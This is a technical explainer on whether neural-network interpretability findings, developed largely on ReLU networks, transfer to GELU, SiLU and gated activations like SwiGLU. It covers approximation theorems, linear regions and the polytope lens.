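# Do interpretability findings survive a change of activation function?

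## What does an activation function do, and why might an interpretation depend on it?

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each neuron in a neural network applies to its weighted input. Without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. For years the usual choice was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most large language models now use smooth functions such as GELU or gated units such as SwiGLU, which multiply two weighted inputs together.

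The move away from ReLU matters to interpretability, the study of what the neurons and connections inside a trained network compute, because researchers developed many of the field's ideas on small ReLU networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the best-known work of this kind, called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from its results. Real networks are also larger and learn from messier data, but the activation function is one difference that researchers can isolate and test.

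### Inside a feed-forward layer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process each token separately and contain the activation function.

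GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and twelve feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained new models on this design and describes each neuron by two vectors of 768 numbers, a read vector w and a write vector c. The neuron's work has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of w with the normalised residual stream z. In many models the neuron also adds a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation.
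2. Apply the activation function φ to that one number. This gives the activation value, a = φ(w·z).
3. Add a times c to the residual stream.

The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Each neuron contributes a multiple of its write vector, which is the same for every input, so the activation function determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

Suppose a neuron's read vector detects French text and its write vector makes French words more likely as the next token. On an English passage, the pre-activation might be −1. With ReLU, the neuron then adds nothing, but with GELU it adds −0.16 times its write vector, which makes French words slightly less likely.

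### The functions

The formulas are short:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x
- SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function; many papers call it Swish
- tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), an older function that levels off at −1 and 1
- SwiGLU(g, u) = SiLU(g)·u

SwiGLU takes two numbers, so a gated neuron has two read vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) calls them the gate vector, which yields g, and the linear input vector, which yields u. Replacing SiLU with GELU gives GeGLU. Removing SiLU leaves the product g·u, and a layer of such neurons is a bilinear layer. Two other functions appear later. Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), is a rounded ReLU that never reaches zero, and squared ReLU is max(0, x)².

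| Function | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| tanh | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| SwiGLU, g = x and u = 2 | −0.48 | −0.54 | 0 | 1.46 | 3.52 |
| SwiGLU, g = x and u = −2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 | −1.46 | −3.52 |

GELU and SiLU are both negative for negative inputs, and they approach zero as the input becomes more negative. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.28.

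*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats ReLU, GELU and SiLU as versions of one construction, in which an input x gets through only if it exceeds a random threshold. If F(x) is the probability that x exceeds the threshold, the average signal that gets through is x·F(x). A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, a normally distributed one gives GELU, and a logistic one gives SiLU. On this view, SiLU and ReLU differ only in how sharply they gate the input, a point that *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) also makes.

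The weights can change that sharpness. Multiplying a SiLU neuron's read vector by 10 and dividing its write vector by 10 changes its effective function to x·σ(10x). At x = −1 this is about −0.00005, which for most purposes is the same as ReLU's output of 0. A SiLU network can therefore contain neurons that behave almost exactly like ReLU neurons, though training may not produce them.

### Five properties an interpretation may lean on

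| Function | Exactly zero over a range of inputs | Never negative | Monotone | Piecewise linear | f(kx) = k·f(x) for positive k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Squared ReLU | yes | yes | yes | no | no, the factor is k² |
| GELU | no | no | no | no | no |
| SiLU | no | no | no | no | no |
| tanh | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Softplus | no | yes | yes | no | no |
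| SwiGLU | no | no | in u only, with g fixed | no | in u only |
| Bilinear | no | no | in either input, with the other fixed | no | in either input alone |

A ReLU neuron that is off on a given input contributes exactly zero, so a researcher can leave it out of the explanation. SiLU is negative for every negative input, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes, so its neurons are never strictly off. A single neuron contributing −0.17 times its write vector hardly matters, but three thousand such contributions might, depending on whether they cancel.

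If an activation function is never negative, a neuron can add its write vector but never subtract it, so describing the write vector also describes the neuron's effect. This is nearly true for GELU and SiLU, whose negative outputs are small. It isn't true for gated units, which multiply the activation function's output by a second linear projection of the input, u. A large negative u can therefore make the activation value large and negative.

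An activation function is monotonic if a higher pre-activation never gives a lower activation value. GELU is not monotonic, and pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5 both give about −0.10, so the activation value alone is not enough to tell which occurred. ReLU also loses information, because it sends every negative number to zero, but it never reverses the order of two inputs. Oskin separates the two problems, reversing order and merging inputs, by training otherwise identical models with different functions: softplus and the logistic function preserve order and keep every input distinct, ReLU only preserves order, and GELU does neither. Both problems occur only for negative inputs. Interpreters often describe a neuron by the texts on which its value is highest, and in that range GELU and SiLU increase with the input, as ReLU does.

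ReLU networks can be analyzed exactly because they are piecewise linear. The slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1, so once we know which neurons are on, we can write the layer as one fixed affine map (a matrix plus a constant). With a smooth activation function, the slope changes from point to point, so such a map is only a local approximation.

Activation functions also differ in how they respond to scaling. Doubling the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron doubles its activation, but the value of GELU at 2 is 1.95, while twice its value at 1 is 1.68. This affects how weights can be interpreted. If a ReLU neuron has no bias, lengthening its read vector and shortening its write vector by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, so the length of the read vector means nothing by itself. In a GELU or SiLU neuron, that length sets the sharpness of the gate. In a SwiGLU neuron, a change in the length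 of the linear input vector can still be offset in the write vector, and Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both also leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Changes to the length or sign of the gate vector cannot be offset in this way.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, whose coordinates are a layer's activation values. The term has no settled definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

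Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes interference, where a readout of one feature also picks up some of the features that overlap with it. If features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of what remains. ReLU is well suited to this because it outputs zero for all negative inputs, so the original toy models of superposition leave open what happens with other functions.

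A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. Superposition is one explanation, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that perfectly perpendicular features can also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of the network's computation. It can be small. The GELU model at the centre of Oskin's study still produced the same next token when all but eight of the feed-forward neurons and attention channels at one position were zeroed.

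### Why neurons are special directions

If features are directions, there is no obvious reason for any of them to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a symmetry argument. Suppose a stretch of network has no activation function, so that h = Wx and y = Vh. If we replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the output is VM⁻¹MWx, which still equals VWx, but the coordinates of h change. Since the network behaves identically under infinitely many choices of axes, there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate of h to be meaningful. This is roughly true of the residual stream.

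With an activation function between the two maps, rotating the pre-activations and later rotating back can change the result. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues say that the activation function "breaks the symmetry" and makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. The architecture treats these axes differently from other directions, which encourages features to align with them.

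The argument applies to any nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, including GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU. In all these networks, it is therefore sensible to ask what a neuron responds to, though the argument doesn't guarantee a clear answer. How strongly features tend to align with individual neurons could well depend on the function.

### What language models use

According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original 2017 transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU. The popular open models available to interpretability researchers also use different activation functions. Most of Meta's OPT models use ReLU. GPT-2 and the Pythia suite use GELU. Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses GeGLU.

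Performance was only a weak reason to adopt gating. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared models trained on 112 billion tokens and found an average score of 42.95 for SwiGLU and 42.79 for GELU. The team kept GELU for its large model because SwiGLU had at first seemed slower, but recommended SwiGLU for future models. By April 2026, Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* listed the replacement of GELU by SwiGLU among the standard refinements since GPT-2.

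The leading open models of 2026 are mostly gated, but several no longer use textbook SwiGLU. Very large activation values can destabilise training, so developers have started to cap them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports clamping u to the range from −10 to 10 and capping the gate part at 10. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 still used SwiGLU in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). Its July successor, the largest open-weight model up to then, uses a function called SiTU-GLU, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the neuron's value as c_4(g)·σ(g)·c_25(u), where c_b(x) = b·tanh(x/b) is a soft cap at ±b, so the value can never exceed 100 in magnitude.

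MiniMax M3 uses another variant, which, according to vLLM's *swiglu_oai* documentation, clamps both inputs and multiplies the gate part by u + β instead of u. If β is not zero, the sign-flip symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze describe no longer holds.

ReLU is also still in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU without a gate, so its neurons can output exactly zero. DeepSeek-V4 uses plain ReLU in the part of its attention that selects which earlier text it attends to, and its developers propose replacing SwiGLU with an elementwise function that takes less compute and needs no exponentials or divisions. A finding that holds only for SwiGLU may therefore become outdated as quickly as one that holds only for ReLU.

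### Three senses in which a finding can survive

Two neurons in a ReLU network can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). What would it mean for this finding to survive a switch to GELU?

Surviving the change could mean that a GELU network can implement the same mechanism. Swapping the function without changing the weights gives 0.68 at x = 1, where the right answer is 1. Scaling the read vectors up by a factor of 10 and the write vectors down by the same factor gives 1.00. A construction like this, or a theorem, shows what a network can compute, but not whether any trained network computes it that way.

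It could also mean that training produces the mechanism again. Only experiments can show this, but someone comparing two activation functions could easily mistake a worse model for a more interpretable one. Oskin trained eight copies of the GELU model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Three ended up clearly worse at predicting text, and all three scored higher than the other five on a measure of how well a neuron's weights reveal its inputs.

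Finally, it could mean that the same method of interpreting a neuron still gives correct answers. Suppose the method lists the texts with the highest activation values and treats the neuron as inactive on all others. Applied to the GELU version of the absolute-value pair, it would find the right texts but be slightly wrong to treat the neurons as inactive elsewhere. Applied to a SwiGLU neuron, it could miss the strongly negative activations, and with them half of what the neuron does, even if training had produced an orderly mechanism.

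How much a method depends on the activation function also varies with the strength of the claim it is meant to support. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a named property from the activations, supports a claim near the bottom of that scale and requires no assumption about the function that produced the activations. An explanation of how the network computes the property has to include that function.

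## Do approximation theorems carry results about ReLU networks over to other activations?

Approximation theorems carry results about ReLU networks over to most common activation functions, provided the results concern which functions a network can compute. An approximation theorem bounds the smallest error that a network of a given size can achieve in approximating a target function. When the target is the output of a ReLU network, the theorem guarantees that a network with another activation function can compute nearly the same output, but it guarantees much less about how that network computes it.

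### A general theorem

*Deep Network Approximation* (Zhang, Lu and Zhao, 2023) proves that a network with a different activation function can match any ReLU network's output to within any error ε > 0 at every input in a bounded set. If the ReLU network has L hidden layers of at most N neurons each, the other network needs at most 2L hidden layers of 3N neurons each. These sizes do not depend on ε, so reducing the error requires different weights but no more neurons.

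The theorem covers LeakyReLU, squared ReLU, ELU, CELU, SELU, softplus, GELU, SiLU, Swish, Mish, the logistic function, tanh, arctan, softsign, SRS and the derivative of SiLU. Many of these need less than the general bound:

| Activation function | Width grows by | Depth grows by |
|---|---|---|
| ELU, CELU, SELU, softplus, GELU, SiLU, Swish, Mish | 1 | 1 |
| LeakyReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Squared ReLU | 3 | 1 |
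| Logistic function, tanh | 3 | 2 |

A GELU or SiLU network can therefore match a ReLU network without being wider or deeper. Zhang and colleagues have not proved that the larger factors in the table are the smallest possible.

The proof first approximates ReLU with a few neurons that use the new activation function. For GELU, one neuron is enough. For tanh, the proof writes ReLU(x) as x times a step function (1 for positive x, 0 otherwise) and approximates x, the step and their product separately. It then replaces every ReLU neuron with this small group of neurons, layer by layer. Because ReLU is continuous, small errors in a layer's inputs cause only small errors in its outputs. There are finitely many layers, so making the replacements accurate enough keeps the final error below ε. The bounded input set keeps the pre-activations in a range where the replacements work.

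### One ReLU neuron from one GELU neuron

The substitute neuron comes from the rescaling introduced earlier, with a general factor k in place of 10. For GELU it computes GELU(kx)/k = x·Φ(kx), which differs from ReLU by

ReLU(x) − GELU(kx)/k = |x|·Φ(−k|x|).

With t = k|x|, the right-hand side becomes t·Φ(−t)/k. The largest value of t·Φ(−t) is about 0.170, the depth of GELU's dip below zero, so the error is at most 0.170/k. The same argument gives a bound of 0.278/k for SiLU. At k = 10, the largest error is 0.017 for GELU, at |x| of about 0.075, and 0.028 for SiLU, at |x| of about 0.13. If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, a GELU neuron has an average error of 0.12 at k = 1 and 0.002 at k = 10.

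The slopes do not converge as well as the values. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but for every k, the slope of GELU(kx)/k is ½ at zero and peaks at about 1.13 a little further right. A gradient-based interpretation method could therefore produce different results for two networks with almost identical outputs.

### The price in weights

In a plain stack of layers, the rescaling only has to enlarge the first weight matrix and the biases, because one layer's division by k cancels the next layer's multiplication. In a transformer, every feed-forward layer has to do its own scaling because it reads from a normalised residual stream. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. For a neuron whose read and write vectors both have length 1, choosing k = 10 raises that sum from 2 to about 100.

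*Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (Tang and Townsend, 2026) proves that the size of a GELU network must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε) to approximate certain sharply curved functions, such as |x|, to within an error of ε. Two ReLU neurons compute |x| exactly, so by Zhang and colleagues' theorem a GELU network of fixed size should be enough. The two results are compatible because Tang and Townsend limit the size of the weights. A GELU neuron imitates ReLU's corner more closely as it bends more sharply, and the second derivative of GELU(kx)/k at zero is about 0.8k, so a sharper bend requires a larger k. If no weight may exceed 10, reaching k = 1,000 takes about three layers in a row. Tang and Townsend obtain the same lower bound for gated units.

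So the imitation is affordable at moderate accuracy. Weights ten times larger are not absurd, and a few extra layers can replace them.

Other theorems about smooth networks are much less realistic. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that smooth networks with six layers of weights can approximate smooth functions at the best possible rate. But for functions of one variable with two bounded derivatives, the proof's limit on weight size grows as ε^(−6.25), where ε is the approximation error, so reducing the error tenfold raises the limit by a factor of almost two million. Smaller weights may well suffice, since the paper leaves open the best trade-off between width and weight size.

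### From ReLU to smooth functions

Replacing a curved activation function with ReLU is harder than the reverse, because finitely many straight pieces can't reproduce a curve exactly. The replacement can be exact if the other function is also piecewise linear. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, replaces a neuron whose activation function has M corners with M + 1 ReLU neurons. A ReLU network can only approximate GELU, for example by connecting points on its curve with straight lines. If the points are evenly spaced a distance h apart, the error is about 0.1h², so an error of 0.001 between −4 and 4 takes roughly 80 ReLU neurons. A single GELU neuron, scaled as GELU(kx)/k with k = 170, approximates ReLU to the same accuracy.

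Multiplication matters most here, since gated units multiply. Yarotsky builds an approximate product from ReLU neurons as follows:

1. Three ReLU neurons make a "tooth", g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1.
2. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time. After s applications the result, g_s, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth.
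3. Subtracting the sawtooths from x, each a quarter of the weight of the one before, gives x² ≈ x − g_1/4 − g_2/16 − … − g_m/4^m. The error is at most 4^(−m−1).
4. Since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), three such squares give a product.

For x and y between −1 and 1, the error of the product is at most 4^(−m). Each square uses 3m neurons, plus two for the absolute value that brings its input into the range from 0 to 1, so the three squares use 9m + 6 in total. The last column of the table is for the same interpolation done in a single hidden layer, which is all that one feed-forward layer of a transformer has.

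| Allowed error in xy | m | Hidden layers | Neurons | Neurons if there is only one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 42 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 6 | 51 | 128 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 11 | 96 | 4,096 |

These figures are for one construction, and a better one could lower them. They also assume connections that skip layers. Without such connections, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses at most five neurons per layer for each square, with a parallel channel to carry x forward.

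Multiplying two numbers takes far fewer GELU neurons than ReLU neurons. For small z, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is close to 0.8z², so two neurons can approximate a square. Four can approximate a product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. With read weights of 0.1 and write weights of about 31, the error stays below 0.007 for x and y between −1 and 1. Tang and Townsend also build their multiplication blocks from the curvature of a smooth function near zero.

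This trick needs small input weights, while approximating ReLU needs large ones. The sum GELU(kx) + GELU(−kx) therefore approximates a multiple of |x| when k is large and a multiple of x² when k is small. With ReLU, the same sum is a multiple of |x| for every k. A diagram showing only the connections and the signs of their weights would be enough to identify the ReLU computation, but identifying the GELU computation also requires knowing the size of the weights.

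### Gated units

Zhang and colleagues' list leaves out gated units, but a short argument extends the result to them. If the linear input u of a SwiGLU neuron is always 1, the neuron is an ordinary SiLU neuron, and rescaling makes it nearly a ReLU neuron. A bias can keep u at 1. In a model without biases, u would have to come from a direction of the residual stream that has the same value on every input.

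Capped activations can imitate a ReLU only over a limited range. DeepSeek-V4 caps the gate part at 10, so when the pre-activation is multiplied by k = 10, the imitation stops working once the original pre-activation exceeds 1. A larger k reduces the error but shrinks the usable range in proportion, so a single neuron's error is about 3% of its range for any k.

Gated units can also multiply two inputs with very few neurons, whereas ReLU networks need many neurons to approximate the product. A single bilinear neuron computes g·u. Two SwiGLU neurons, one with both of its inputs negated, also sum to exactly g·u, because SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g.

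But a bilinear layer cannot approximate ReLU to arbitrary accuracy, no matter how many neurons it has. Zhang and colleagues point out that polynomial activation functions fail in general, because a network of fixed size then computes a polynomial of limited degree, which cannot approximate |x| beyond a certain accuracy. One bilinear layer computes a quadratic, and the best quadratic approximation to ReLU between −1 and 1 has a maximum error of 1/16. More layers raise the degree and reduce the error. Removing the SiLU from a gated unit therefore changes what a layer can compute more than replacing ReLU with GELU does.

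Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, measured how the multiplication in gated units affects approximation error. Gated units with a ReLU gate are piecewise quadratic, so in one dimension their error should fall as n⁻³ in the number of neurons n, compared with n⁻² for plain ReLU networks. In a fit to a smooth curve, the measured exponents were −3.08 and −2.13, respectively. On a dataset of California house prices, however, both kinds of network improved at the same slow rate, with an exponent of −0.09. Queiruga cautions that the functions large models must learn may not be smooth enough for the multiplication to help.

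### Which claims transfer

The theorem carries positive results over from ReLU to GELU. If a ReLU network can compute a set of features on a bounded set of inputs, a GELU network of the same width and depth can do so with a small additional error. Exact results become approximate, though some remain exact. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) notes that ReLU can pass a number through a layer exactly, whereas a single GELU neuron can only approximate this. Two GELU neurons can do it exactly, because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x.

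Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction, from GELU to ReLU. If no GELU network of a certain size can get within some error of a function, no ReLU network of that size can do better, because a GELU network of the same size could approximate the ReLU network as closely as desired. A proof that ReLU networks cannot do something does not by itself show that GELU networks cannot. Lower bounds on computing with superposed features, for example, need either a separate proof for each activation function or an argument that does not depend on the choice of activation.

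Liu and colleagues describe a limit on ReLU networks that does not apply to networks with smooth activation functions. For a ReLU network with L layers of weights and N parameters, the worst-case error over smooth functions of one variable cannot fall much faster than N^(−(L−1)), however smooth the functions are. In a small experiment with two-layer networks learning a smooth function, test error also fell faster with additional data for tanh and GELU than for ReLU, although Liu and colleagues can't rule out that differences in optimisation contributed.

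### The same function by another mechanism

These results don't show that the neurons play the same roles. One bilinear neuron, four GELU neurons or 42 ReLU neurons spread over five layers can compute a product, with outputs that agree to within 0.01, but the three circuits are quite different. The tanh construction replaces one ReLU neuron with several neurons in two layers, so a label such as "detects French" may not fit any single tanh neuron. In the GELU construction, each ReLU neuron has a GELU counterpart that keeps its label, but this holds only for the particular GELU network in the proof, not for every GELU network that computes the same function.

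Even when the activation function is fixed, a network's behaviour doesn't determine its mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on Boolean functions and small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests against the same network. A match in behaviour between a ReLU and a GELU network is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

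### Does training find the imitation?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that universal approximation theorems give neither the parameter values nor a way for an algorithm to find them. Zhang and colleagues' proof does supply weights, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce them.

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They trained networks with the function x·Φ(λx), which equals GELU(λx)/λ, and let each layer learn its own λ. This is the k of the rescaling argument, restricted to values of at least 1. By their criterion, a close match to ReLU takes a λ of about 160. The learned averages were far lower:

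| Network | Average learned λ |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, text | 1.00 to 1.24 |
| DeiT, images | 1.19 to 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, images | 1.65 to 2.64 |
| Small feed-forward networks | 2.45 to 8.67 |

The transformers stayed close to ordinary GELU, but this result is only suggestive. All runs started with λ between 1 and 2, and the parametrisation makes λ slow to move near 1. The read weights can also sharpen a gate without any change in λ. Still, the GPT-2 runs whose layers started spread between 1 and 2 ended with an average λ of 1.24, so training did not push them towards ReLU.

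The same doubt applies to the deep ReLU constructions, so Yarotsky's may be a poor guide to how even a trained ReLU network multiplies. It depends on sawtooths whose number of teeth doubles with every layer. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, note that randomly initialised networks are very unlikely to have that many linear pieces. When they constrained the weights to keep the doubling throughout training, their networks approximated convex functions of one variable several orders of magnitude more accurately than networks with ordinary random starts. Ordinary training did not reach the efficient solution, even though it existed for both sets of networks.

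## What is left of the piecewise-linear picture when the activation is smooth or gated?

The linear pieces of a ReLU network are useful for analysing trained networks as well as for constructing them. Within each piece, the network computes a single affine map, which is far easier to analyse than the full network. GELU and SwiGLU networks have no such pieces. The signs of their pre-activations still usefully label each input, and a linear map can still reproduce the output exactly for any single input, but neighbouring inputs no longer share that map.

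### Regions and masks

Take a network with two hidden ReLU layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. For a given input x, let D₁ be a diagonal matrix, or mask, with a 1 for every first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Let D₂ be the mask of the second layer. Multiplying by the mask has the same effect as applying ReLU, so the output is

F(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

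*Navigating the Deep* (2025) writes out the same product for any number of layers. Only the masks depend on x, so all inputs with the same masks share one matrix and one constant. These inputs form a linear region, and the list of 0s and 1s in their masks is the region's activation pattern.

A first-layer neuron switches at the flat surface where its pre-activation is zero. Every neuron therefore adds one linear inequality to a region's description. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these inequalities together define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that may extend to infinity. The switching surfaces of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers.

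A network usually has far too many linear regions to list. A single ReLU layer the size of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, could have more than 10^748. *Causal Explanations* reports that some algorithms can find every region of a network with thousands of neurons. That can only be feasible when the network has few inputs.

Each region may also contain few real inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recorded the activation patterns of a small two-layer ReLU transformer on 220,738 samples and found 67,313 different patterns in the first feed-forward layer and 145,834 in the second. At least 48% of the second layer's patterns must have occurred only once, so although a region's inputs in principle all share one map, many regions in this network contained only one sample.

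### A tent with rounded corners

Three ReLU neurons make a tent, the same shape as Yarotsky's tooth but twice as wide:

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but only four occur here:

| Inputs | Neurons on | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | 2 − x |
| x above 2 | all three | 0 |

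With ReLU, the peak at x = 1 is exactly 1. If GELU replaces ReLU and the weights stay the same, the middle neuron still contributes nothing at x = 1, because its pre-activation is zero. The other two contribute GELU(1) + GELU(−1) = Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.68. With the sharper function GELU(kx)/k, the peak is 2Φ(k) − 1, which is 0.997 at k = 3. With SiLU sharpened the same way, the peak is tanh(k/2), which reaches 0.997 at a k of about 6.6.

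| Function | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| GELU | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SiLU | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| GELU(kx)/k, k = 3 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.997 | 0.85 |

The k = 3 version is less accurate than its peak suggests. At x = 1.25 it is too high by 0.10, which is close to the most the middle neuron can contribute, given that it counts double and the error bound is 0.170/k per neuron. The slopes are even less accurate. Halfway down the right side, the slope is −1.38, compared with −1 for the ReLU tent. Someone reading the weights of any of these networks would correctly describe a bump centred on 1, but knowing which neurons are on determines the slope only in the ReLU network.

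### Max-affine splines

Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk developed a general theory of such pieces. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

s(x) = max over r of (a_r·x + b_r)

A max-affine spline is the maximum of several affine functions. ReLU is the case with two pieces, 0 and w·x + b. *Mad Max* (2018) shows that every continuous, convex, piecewise affine function can be written this way. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) treats a layer with ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value or max-pooling as a stack of these splines, one per neuron. A deep network is a composition of such layers and need not be convex.

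One attraction of the theory is that the regions don't have to be specified separately, because whichever affine function is largest at x determines the region. The theory also connects neurons to clustering. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a read vector w and a bias of −½|w|². It is on exactly when w·x > ½|w|², which means x is closer to w than to the origin. The neuron therefore sorts its inputs into two clusters by nearest centre, as K-means does.

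The theory, which requires an activation to be piecewise affine and convex, is still in use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) builds on it, and tools such as *SplineCam* (2023) and *AffineLens* (2026) compute the regions of piecewise affine networks exactly. GELU and SiLU meet neither condition, since they are curved and their dip below zero makes them non-convex. Softplus is convex, so it is the maximum of its tangent lines, but it does not meet the first condition because it has infinitely many of them.

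### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed regions as units of interpretation, to supplement neurons and directions. Their main objection to directions was that scaling an activation vector can change its meaning. If a feature is a direction, lengthening the vector should only strengthen the feature. But in InceptionV1, an image classifier, lengthening a hidden activation vector for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah. Scaling can switch later neurons on or off, and region boundaries mark exactly where this happens, which can't be determined from the direction alone.

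Black and colleagues call the activation pattern over a chosen run of layers a spline code. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one neuron, so they usually have similar affine maps. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of entries where they differ, is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

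The experiments tested three predictions, with mixed results.

Each region should have a single meaning, even where neurons and directions have several. Black and colleagues clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes also worked, even though a code keeps only one bit per neuron. One cluster in GPT-2 grouped "http" with "https". This is fairly weak support for regions, since similar inputs should also produce similar vectors on the directions view. Black and colleagues also used a standard matrix factorisation to extract 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2, and found them largely monosemantic.

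Boundaries should be denser between different classes than within one class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors. Pairs from different classes had more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. It did not appear in an untrained network. These results make this the best evidence of the three that training places boundaries meaningfully.

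Finally, when a vector is scaled up or down, the model's prediction should change where boundaries are dense. This expectation mostly failed. Boundaries were dense in a shell about halfway between the activation vector and the origin, but predictions also changed far outside that shell, where boundaries were sparse. The same shell appeared for vectors of random noise.

GPT-2 uses GELU, so strictly speaking it has no polytopes. Black and colleagues obtained its codes by thresholding, and acknowledged that smooth functions give the regions curved or blurred edges. These codes are well defined, but they no longer determine the affine map. A GELU neuron that counts as on can have any slope from 0.5 to 1.13, and one that counts as off can have any slope from −0.13 to 0.5. The GPT-2 clusters therefore show that the signs of pre-activations contain a lot of information about meaning, but not that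 GPT-2 processes the inputs in a cluster in the same way. The measurements of boundary density all come from InceptionV1, which uses ReLU.

Transformers pose other problems for the lens, whatever their activation function. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each feed-forward layer, so lengthening the whole vector doesn't change which neurons in that layer are on. The scaling factor also depends on every feature present, which would make it hard to keep one feature's strength within a particular region. Both points favour directions over regions. But the two views can coincide when every boundary passes through the origin, because each region is then a cone, and scaling a vector never takes it out of its cone.

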